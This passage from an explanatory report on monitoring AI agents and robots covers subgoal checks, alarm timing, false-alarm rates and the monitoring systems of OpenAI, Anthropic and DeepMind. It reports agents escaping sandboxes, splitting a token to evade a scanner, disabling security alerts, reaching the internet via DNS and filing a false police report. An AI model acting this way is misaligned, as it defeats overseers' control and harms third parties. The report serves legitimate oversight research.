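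The method helped most in a task where the robot has to push a block into a gap and use it as a bridge. The robot succeeded in 37.4% of runs with this method, compared with 5.9% with HIRO and none with a third method. In Ant Push, it succeeded in 18.6% of runs, and the difference from the other methods was well within the margin of error. Most runs failed in both tasks, despite the tight cluster in the plots.

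For monitoring, the amount of scatter is also an incomplete measure. The average squared distance between the subgoal and the end point has two parts:

average squared miss = spread of the end points + (distance from their average to the subgoal)²

If a worker always stops the robot exactly 1 metre south of its subgoal, the spread is zero, so this method would treat the subgoal as perfectly reliable, even if there is a staircase at that spot and the robot falls down it every time. Srivastava and Jerath mention two alternatives, the average squared miss and a measure that averages only the worst cases. The worst cases matter for safety, and a plain average can obscure them. If a robot misses by 10 centimetres in 95 runs and by 3 metres in 5, its average miss is only about 25 centimetres.

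None of these measures covers the route. A worker that breaks the vase and then stops exactly on target has a miss of zero.

### Robots that don't need the plan

Robots with written or visual plans raise a more basic problem, because the plan may have almost no effect on the movements. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, tested this on a system they adapted from π0.5. Its upper level sets waypoints, each specifying a target position for the arm, whether the gripper should be open, and how long the movement should take. They erased the target by replacing it with the arm's current position, and kept everything else the same, including the random noise from which the lower level generates its movements.

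Altering the targets changed the movements by only 0.6% as much as a fresh draw of random noise did. Swapping the main camera image changed them by 281% of that noise baseline, and swapping the instruction changed them by 158%. Over 500 simulated runs of long tasks, erasing the targets did not reduce the 91% success rate. The lower level had access to both the images and the user's instruction, so it could do the task without the targets.

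This matters more for intervention than for prediction. The targets might still have been good forecasts of where the arm would go, because the upper level based them on the same images and instruction. But if a monitor had replaced a dangerous target with a safe one, the arm would probably have made the dangerous movement anyway.

Xie and colleagues then changed the design so that the target reached every layer of the lower level. During training, they added noise to the target and sometimes removed it, so that the lower level would keep using the camera. Erasing the target now changed the movements by 42.6% of the noise baseline and reduced the success rate from 96.2% to 88.8%. The targets affected how the robot moved, but it could still do most of the tasks without them.

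A version without those precautions had the opposite problem and relied too heavily on its targets. Erasing them changed its movements by 348% of the baseline, but it completed only 15% of tasks because it made too little use of what the camera showed. Such a robot would be easier to steer through its subgoals, but it might also be slower to react to a hand in its path. A designer who wants goal monitoring to work therefore has to make the worker depend on the subgoal while still responding to what the camera shows.

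The researchers built the system for these experiments and trained each version only once. The result may not apply to π0.5 as Black and colleagues describe it, because its action stage does not receive the overall task. Withholding the task from the worker, as π0.5 and Director both do, is probably the simplest way to make the worker's actions depend on its subgoals.

### Correct plans, wrong actions

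In other cases, the robot's plan is correct but its actions don't carry it out. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot model that writes a plan in words before it moves. On familiar tasks, the written plans were 100% accurate, and most failures came from the actions. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot picked up the cream cheese. A monitor reading only the plan would have been wrong about what the robot did.

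To reduce these failures, Wu and colleagues have the model propose several sequences of actions, predict the outcome of each in simulation, and use a vision-language model to choose the one that best matches the plan. This improved success on familiar tasks by 8%. The method would complement a goal monitor, since approving a subgoal is more useful if a second check makes sure that the actions achieve it. But the check needs accurate predictions, which are harder to get in a real kitchen than in a simulator. Because it selects for a match with the plan, it could also accept a sequence that picks up the soup but knocks over a glass.

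Two surveys from 2026 explain why a robot can cause harm even when it follows a valid plan. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that language leaves out the forces, friction and timing that determine whether a movement is safe. Its example is grasping a fragile glass quickly, which may require more acceleration than friction can support.

Knowing a robot's subgoal is not enough to predict whether its motor commands will achieve it. Suppose a gripper presses on each side of a 0.3-kilogram glass with a force of 5 newtons, and the coefficient of friction is 0.4. Friction can then support 2 × 0.4 × 5 = 4 newtons. The glass weighs about 2.9 newtons, so the robot can accelerate it upwards at up to about 3.5 metres per second squared before it slips. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.3, the limit drops to about 0.2 metres per second squared.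 The same motor commands could therefore lift the glass when it is dry and drop it when it is wet, although the subgoal is "pick up the glass" in both cases.

Ma and colleagues also describe execution drift, in which simplified physics, changes in the scene and small errors in the estimated positions of objects gradually make the movement deviate from the plan. Individually safe steps can add up to harm. In an assembly task, for example, tightening the bolts in a plausible order can leave the finished part weak because each bolt shifts the stresses.

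*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these failures to the planner's simplified description of the world. A planner may record an object as "reachable" when clutter blocks the way to it. The motion planner may then reject the plan before the robot moves, which wastes time but does no damage. Other mistakes stay hidden until the robot touches something several steps later. These surveys explain how the failures happen but don't establish how common they are.

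### Separate checks on plans and actions

*SAFEMIND* (2025) gives some figures on how much checking actions adds to checking plans. In its GPT-4o-based agent, a planner writes a high-level plan and an executor turns it into a list of actions such as "open the microwave door". The researchers added three safety checks one after another. The first covers the task and the second the plan, and both give the agent relevant safety rules. The third covers the list of actions and sends it back for revision if it breaks a rule.

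They tested the agent on four kinds of task:

- dangerous instructions, such as pouring hot water near a dog;
- dangerous surroundings, such as a cat inside the microwave that the robot is supposed to turn on;
- steps that are safe only in the right order, such as filling a pot before heating it;
- explicit conditions, such as pouring oil into the pan no more than two steps after switching on the stove.

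The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent broke no safety rule.

| Checks in use | Dangerous instructions | Dangerous surroundings | Order of steps | Explicit conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | 37.2 | 54.5 | 77.6 |
| Task | 42.4 | 56.1 | 72.6 | 77.8 |
| Task and plan | 56.9 | 72.6 | 76.4 | 78.5 |
| Task, plan and actions | 58.1 | 72.8 | 78.5 | 92.5 |

With dangerous surroundings, the plan check raised the safety rate by 16.5 points and the action check added only 0.2. With explicit conditions, the plan check added 0.7 points and the action check added 14. One reason is that a plan can be too coarse to show a timing error. "Heat the pan and add oil" looks fine, but the robot may switch on the stove and then take four more actions to fetch the oil.

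Even with all three checks, the agent met only 84.0% of the timing conditions, compared with 98.0% of the ordering conditions. Language models often miscount steps, but a shield could count them reliably with a simple counter.

The comparison probably exaggerates how differently the plan and action checks perform. The task and plan checks used 300 general safety rules that the researchers had derived from the first three kinds of task. The researchers had no such rules for the fourth kind, so the plan check was at a disadvantage there. They also always added the action check last, after the other two had dealt with many hazards, so its small gains elsewhere don't show how well it would work alone.

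Both checks in *SAFEMIND* also operate well above the level of motor commands. GPT-4 judged written lists of actions that no robot carried out, so "Pick up the glass" would pass the action check even if a robot would drop the glass.

### Conditions lost in delegation

Actions can diverge from subgoals when one language-model agent hands work to another. In a case OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, an agent weakened a safety condition when it passed a task to a subagent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

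This kind of loss should be easier to detect than a slipping glass, because both versions of the instruction are in words. Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy a shared folder and delete nothing without a backup, and the agent tells its subagent to "tidy the folder and delete files as appropriate". This subgoal sounds reasonable by itself, so a monitor that had nothing else might approve it. A monitor that also had the user's instruction could detect that the backup condition was missing.

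A monitor has to compare each message with the original instruction. If each handover independently had a 95% chance of preserving a condition, the condition would survive four handovers only about 81% of the time. A monitor that compared each message only with the previous one could also miss a condition that became slightly vaguer at each step.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers should first measure whether the subgoal influences the actions at all. Xie and colleagues' method of erasing the subgoal is a good start, but swapping it would be more informative for safety. Researchers could put a knife and a spoon on a table, change the subgoal from "pick up the knife" to "pick up the spoon", and record which one the robot takes. If it still takes the knife, rejecting its subgoals will not make it safer.

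The next step would be to give the worker the same harmless subgoal many times, from many starting states, and record the route, the end point, the forces on objects and any damage. Some of these trials have to run on a physical robot. Kim and colleagues warn that evidence about a plan, a movement or physical contact cannot replace evidence about the other two, so a plan that passes every check in a simulator doesn't show that the gripper will hold the glass.

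These tests would estimate the probability that a harmless subgoal leads to harm, a risk that even a perfect goal monitor cannot remove. Suppose 20 of 1,000 approved subgoals led to harm, and reviewers later judged that 5 of those 20 were harmful subgoals the monitor had missed. A perfect goal monitor would have prevented the harm from those 5. The harm in the other 15 cases came from how the worker pursued harmless subgoals, so preventing it would require a better worker or a check on its actions.

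Researchers should also vary how long each subgoal lasts, because a longer one gives the worker more time to depart from what the monitor approved. Srivastava and Jerath tried intervals from 5 to 100 steps in the ant maze. The robot finished fastest with a new subgoal every 10 steps, and learning became unstable at 50 or more. They measured completion time but not harm along the way. Measuring both would show whether shorter subgoals reduce harm enough to justify the extra checks.

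## Whether an alarm can prevent the harm

A monitor that correctly recognizes a dangerous subgoal prevents nothing unless something stops the agent in time. Four delays add up: the wait until the next check starts, the check itself, the decision about what to do, and the time the agent needs to stop. The alarm helps only if

wait + check + decision + stopping < time until the harm

Suppose a household robot is rolling at 1 metre per second towards a staircase 2 metres ahead, and its new subgoal will take it over the edge. If a monitor starts checking the subgoal at once, takes 0.7 seconds and then brakes the robot automatically over another half metre, the robot stops after 1.2 metres. If the monitor runs only once a second, the robot may travel a further metre before the check starts, which would take it over the edge before it could stop. If the robot keeps rolling while its owner takes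 five seconds to answer a question, it will fall even if the monitor is perfect.

### From fractions of a second to hours

Director's manager sets a new goal every 0.16 seconds. A vision-language monitor like EMBGuard can run only one or two checks a second, so the manager would set three or four more goals before the monitor finished checking the first.

In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of robots that run on vision-language models, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that a safety check can take so long that a correct decision comes too late to help. They also point out that physical harm may be irreversible, so a filter cannot correct it afterwards the way it might remove harmful text.

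Language-model agents usually leave more time to respond to an alarm, because they may work for minutes or hours before they do any damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. It instead followed the task's instructions, which were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results.

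An hour is plenty of time for a monitor to notice a subgoal such as "find a way out of the sandbox". The last step, the post, left much less time. OpenAI closed it quickly, but several people had already seen the new method and used it in their own work. A goal monitor is most likely to help during the slow preparation, and a check on the final action has to work before that action takes effect.

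### Veto, replace, ask or halt

The mildest response to a flag is a veto, which rejects the subgoal and lets the agent choose another. A false alarm then does little harm. But the agent still has the same task and may try to get the same result another way. In a second case from OpenAI, a model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner blocked it for using an authentication token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. A monitor that vetoes one step therefore needs a record of what the agent was attempting. A limit on repeated vetoes, such as Claude Code's limit of three in a row, also gives some protection.

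Replacing the goal lets the agent keep working, but toward something safer. The monitor or the manager has to supply the new goal, that goal has to be checked too, and the worker has to follow it. The robot that Xie and colleagues tested would not have followed a new goal, since erasing its targets hardly changed its movements.

Asking a person is useful when the monitor can detect possible harm but can't determine whether the user would accept it. After these incidents, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the model's whole run so far, pauses the session when it finds signs of a bypass and alerts the user. If the alarm is false, the user lets the work continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI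 has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

The agent has to pause while it waits for an answer, and designers have to decide what it does if nobody answers. If it continues by default, asking achieves nothing when the person is asleep. Stopping by default is safer, as long as stopping does not itself cause harm.

A halt therefore needs a safe resting state, one where the system can stay without acting or causing harm. A robot arm above an empty table is probably in such a state. An arm tipping a pan of hot oil isn't, and neither is a car in the fast lane of a motorway. In the earlier shield example, a robot on the wet floor may slide into the stairwell whatever it tries to do, so an order to halt has to reach it before it leaves the dry square.

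Stopping a software agent can cause similar problems. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave some records in both places and others in neither, so engineers need a saved version to return to. Halting an orchestrator is also of limited use if its subagents keep working. With a system like Kimi K2.6, the order to stop might have to reach as many as 300 subagents.

The agent must not be able to disable the alarm, even by mistake. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include the monitoring system's notifications and disabled security alerts. Even a monitor that identifies every dangerous goal can be useless if the agent controls the channel that carries its warnings.

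### Goals that go out of date

A subgoal that is safe when the monitor approves it, such as "put the pan on the burner," can become dangerous seconds later if a child reaches for the stove. *Emergency Action Termination for Immediate Reaction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Bortkiewicz et al., 2022) addresses the same problem for ordinary performance. In most hierarchical agents, the worker pursues a goal for a while without any check on whether it is still worth reaching, even though random events can make it obsolete.

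In the method Bortkiewicz and colleagues developed, the upper level keeps checking the current goal while the worker pursues it. If the goal becomes inadequate, the upper level replaces it immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled choice. The researchers wanted to combine the fast learning of a hierarchical agent with the quick reactions of a single-level agent, and they tested the method in seven simulated environments.

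Their agent checks whether a goal still serves the task, not whether it has become harmful, but a goal monitor could use the same mechanism to withdraw approval while the agent is still pursuing the goal. Rechecking Director's goal at every step would take 3,000 checks a minute instead of 375, and each additional check could raise a false alarm. Replacing goals frequently could also make an agent switch back and forth between two goals and reach neither, which may itself be a hazard if the agent is a robot in a doorway.

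### How often to check

Checking at every step may be unnecessary when an agent is doing well. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, measured the trade-off in how often to check, using language-model agents that fix software bugs. At each inspection, a second model reads the recent steps and the agent's proposed next action. It can let the action run and add advice, or discard the action before it runs and make the agent choose again.

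In the first experiment, a monitor inspected the agent at fixed intervals on 300 tasks, 155 of which the agent had failed without a monitor. The agent solved 23.87% of those 155 tasks when inspected every 3 steps and 14.19% when inspected every 15. On the other 145 tasks, which it had solved without a monitor, it succeeded at least 88.28% of the time at every interval. Inspecting every 3 steps instead of every 15 raised the amount of text the models processed by 40 to 50%.

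Wang and colleagues therefore made the interval, I, depend on the last verdict:

- after advice, I becomes the smaller of I + δ and a fixed maximum, where δ is a set number of steps;
- after a discarded action, I returns to its starting value.

With this schedule, one type of agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks than it did without a monitor, and another solved 47 more. These gains are large, but they measure success at fixing bugs and provide little evidence about preventing harm. In the preliminary test, the monitor was a more capable model than the agent, so some of the benefit probably came from better advice.

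This kind of schedule is weak for safety because good behavior lengthens the gaps between inspections. Suppose the interval starts at 3 steps and grows by 2 after each good verdict, up to 15. After six good verdicts, the agent takes 15 steps between inspections, and it could copy a customer list and send it away well within that gap. An agent that wanted to avoid the monitor would only have to behave well for a while. It would be better to let a high criticality score on the next subgoal trigger an immediate check, however well the agent has behaved.

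### The arithmetic of false alarms

Frequent checks make even a small false alarm rate expensive. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless goals, one minute in Director's maze produces

375 × 0.01 = 3.75 false alarms,

or almost four. Over an hour, that comes to 225. To get down to one false alarm an hour, the rate would have to be about 1 in 22,500. Many of Director's goals are nearly identical, so the alarms would probably arrive in clusters, and a system that grouped them would interrupt less often. The average number of wrongly flagged goals would stay the same. A household robot with 100 subgoals an hour would have about one false alarm an hour at the 1% rate, which some owners might tolerate.

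The rarity of danger causes a second problem. With ten unsafe plans in 1,000, about one in sixteen of PlanGuard-2B's alarms would be genuine. Suppose instead that only one plan in 1,000 is unsafe, and that a monitor is right 87% of the time on both safe and unsafe plans. Out of 100,000 plans, 100 are unsafe and the monitor catches 87 of them. It also flags 13% of the 99,900 safe plans, or 12,987. The share of its flags that are correct is

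87 / (87 + 12,987) ≈ 0.7%

Only about one alarm in 150 is genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, a monitor that catches the same share of unsafe plans would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09%, down from 13%.

Few people would keep reading such alarms carefully, as the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers suggests. A robot that halted at every flag would also stop for about one in eight safe plans, and its owner would soon switch the monitor off.

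One remedy is to send each flag to a second check and then a third. Suppose all three are 87% accurate on both kinds of plan and make their mistakes independently. Starting from the same 100,000 plans, the numbers are:

| Number of checks that flag the plan | Unsafe plans left | Safe plans left | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 87 | 12,987 | 0.7% |
| Two | 76 | 1,688 | 4.3% |
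| Three | 66 | 219 | 23% |

At a minute per flag, a person would need about 218 hours to review the flags from the first check and under five hours to review those from the third. But the three checks together miss 34 of the 100 unsafe plans, while the first alone misses 13. Designers can catch some of these by making the first check more sensitive. The calculation also assumes that the monitors' errors are independent, but three monitors that use similar models and the same camera image will often make the same mistake, so the later checks would remove fewer false alarms.

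### Safety margins

Another way to save attention is to spend it on the moments when a mistake would be most costly. Grushin and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the criticality of a moment by what would happen if the agent acted at random for a while:

criticality = expected reward under the agent's normal policy − expected reward if its next n actions are random

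Grushin and colleagues measure how much depends on the agent's next few actions, whereas Spielberg and Azaria, for their criticality threshold, score the potential harm of a subgoal. For example, a car can survive several random steering movements in an empty car park but not on a mountain road.

Measuring true criticality directly is impractical during use, because it means trying the random actions. They therefore use a proxy that is quick to calculate and tends to rise with true criticality. From the proxy they estimate a safety margin, the largest number of random actions the agent could take with high confidence that the loss of reward would stay within a tolerable limit. Suppose an agent's expected score is 100. If one random action would lower that to 98, two to 95 and three to 80, and the tolerable loss is 10, the margin is two actions.

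In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. A supervisor who watched only those moments could in principle prevent nearly half the losses, over nine times as many as by watching a random 5%. If a goal monitor in Director's maze could select moments to check equally well, it could check only 5% of the goals, or about 19 a minute instead of 375. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would then raise a false alarm about once every five minutes.

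A margin also roughly shows how much time is available. At 50 actions a second, a margin of 25 actions lasts half a second, which is enough for Safe-Guard but too short for most of EMBGuard's checks. When the margin shrinks below the time a check takes, the robot could slow down before the check starts.

However, over half the losses in Beamrider fell outside the watched 5%. These were also losses of game score, and an agent can do serious harm without losing any reward. Safety margins are further limited for goal monitoring because they are based on random actions. When an office agent is about to send a customer list to a competitor, a few random keystrokes would probably do no damage, so the margin would be large. The danger is that the agent will carry out its plan competently. Safety margins are a good way to decide when to guard against slips, but a monitor looking for harmful goals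 also needs a measure based on the goal.

### How OpenAI responds to an alarm

AI companies now monitor their own agents, and their systems show how these calculations work out in practice. OpenAI's system used to be slower. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (March 2026) described a monitor that reviewed agents' sessions after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people.

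OpenAI expanded the system after the Hugging Face break-in, which had begun in evaluations where its misalignment monitors were not running. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out four layers. Each one costs more to run than the last and deals with fewer cases, much like the three checks in the table above:

- Layer 0 consists of probes that read the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. It also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear, in case they have missed something.
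- Layer 1 is a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the full history, reconstruct what happened and run code in isolation. One version looks for security incidents that need a response, and another looks for behaviour worth studying.
- Layer 3, for sensitive work, compares the agent's record with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person.

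According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI uses the reviewer without the probes for reinforcement learning of the most advanced models and for internal use of Codex, its programming agent. The reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work to free up memory. A long turn therefore delays the check, and OpenAI is moving towards intervals of at most 30 minutes.

When paging is on, a high-priority alert typically reaches the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. Even with the new intervals, an agent that misbehaved just after a check could continue for roughly 45 minutes before anyone was alerted. That is far too slow to prevent a robot from causing harm, but it may be fast enough to interrupt a long software attack.

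OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors in place. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging evidence about timing, because most of the damage came long after the first clear sign of trouble. But it is weaker evidence that the monitors would detect a new kind of attack, which might be harder to recognize, because OpenAI had strengthened them in response to this incident. The replay also doesn't show whether the people on duty would have interpreted the alert correctly and acted on it.

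In a live case in September, a model in training used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. The alarm came after the model had reached the internet, so it limited the possible damage but didn't prevent the breach.

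Containment and monitoring help each other. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now thinks it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, behind several barriers. Each barrier an agent has to get through gives the monitors more time and another event to detect.

False alarms still keep OpenAI from paging people around the clock for all its work. It does so only for the training of its most advanced models. It pages for other activity only during working hours, and not at all for internal Codex traffic. When paging is limited to working hours, an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is twice the lead time in the replay. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This is a sensible default for computer work, where a pause usually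 does little harm.

The system also lets training continue during an investigation, so the agent may keep working. If a training example triggers a monitor, OpenAI keeps the example and leaves its reward unchanged, so that the model does not learn to hide its misbehaviour. A version of the system for customers can pause a conversation and prompt the user to review it, and businesses can send the alerts to their own security teams. OpenAI's staff do not routinely review these cases.

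### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and review after the fact

Anthropic relies more on later review to monitor the agents its own staff use. The technology news site Diario TI (2026), citing Anthropic's August risk report, says that an automated system reads transcripts of internal use after the event, using models weaker than the ones they monitor. This system is separate from the blocking classifier in Claude Code.

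Anthropic checks some of its traffic only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, a type of misbehaviour would have to appear in 347 transcripts before there was an even chance that the sample included one of them. At OpenAI's 5% rate, it would have to appear in 14. A small random sample is therefore unlikely to catch a rare event. The two companies use sampling for different traffic, so the figures can't be used to judge which has the better system.

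The delay can be long. One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and the company discovered the report 72 days later, on 28 September, according to The Hacker News as cited by Diario TI. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's human review ran days behind.

A monitor can be less likely to raise an alarm when it can read the agent's reasoning. In an incident with Anthropic's model Mythos 5, METR found that the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. A plausible explanation is that the monitor accepted the justifications in the model's reasoning. This strengthens the case for hiding the stated goal from at least one monitor.

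Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 that treats its agents as possible insider threats and measures monitoring by coverage, detection and response time. The three measures work together. If monitors cover 90% of an agent's activity, detect 80% of the harmful actions they cover, and trigger a response in time for half of those, they prevent

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%

of the harmful actions. Doubling the share of responses that arrive in time would do far more than perfecting the detector.

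DeepMind's prototype reviewed about a million completed tasks by programming agents, and the company based a live monitor for its agent Gemini Spark on it. Most of the events the prototype flagged came from misunderstandings or overeagerness, with no sign of hostile intent. In such cases, pausing the agent and clarifying the instruction is probably better than shutting it down. Outside reviewers have found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, while Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's.

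The published figures are not enough to calculate how much harm any of these systems prevents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by the AI governance research group GovAI, examines how companies test their after-the-fact review. Companies usually write synthetic attacks (transcripts in which an agent does something harmful) and count how many the monitor flags. Anthropic reported the share its monitor flagged, but not how many of those transcripts got past the later filters and reached a person. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every case that employees had flagged independently, which is weaker evidence if the employees noticed only the obvious ones.

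GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, the share that those reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. The synthetic-attack percentages mean little unless the attacks resemble real ones. OpenAI's October post gave an unusually clear figure for the delay in one incident but no detection rates.
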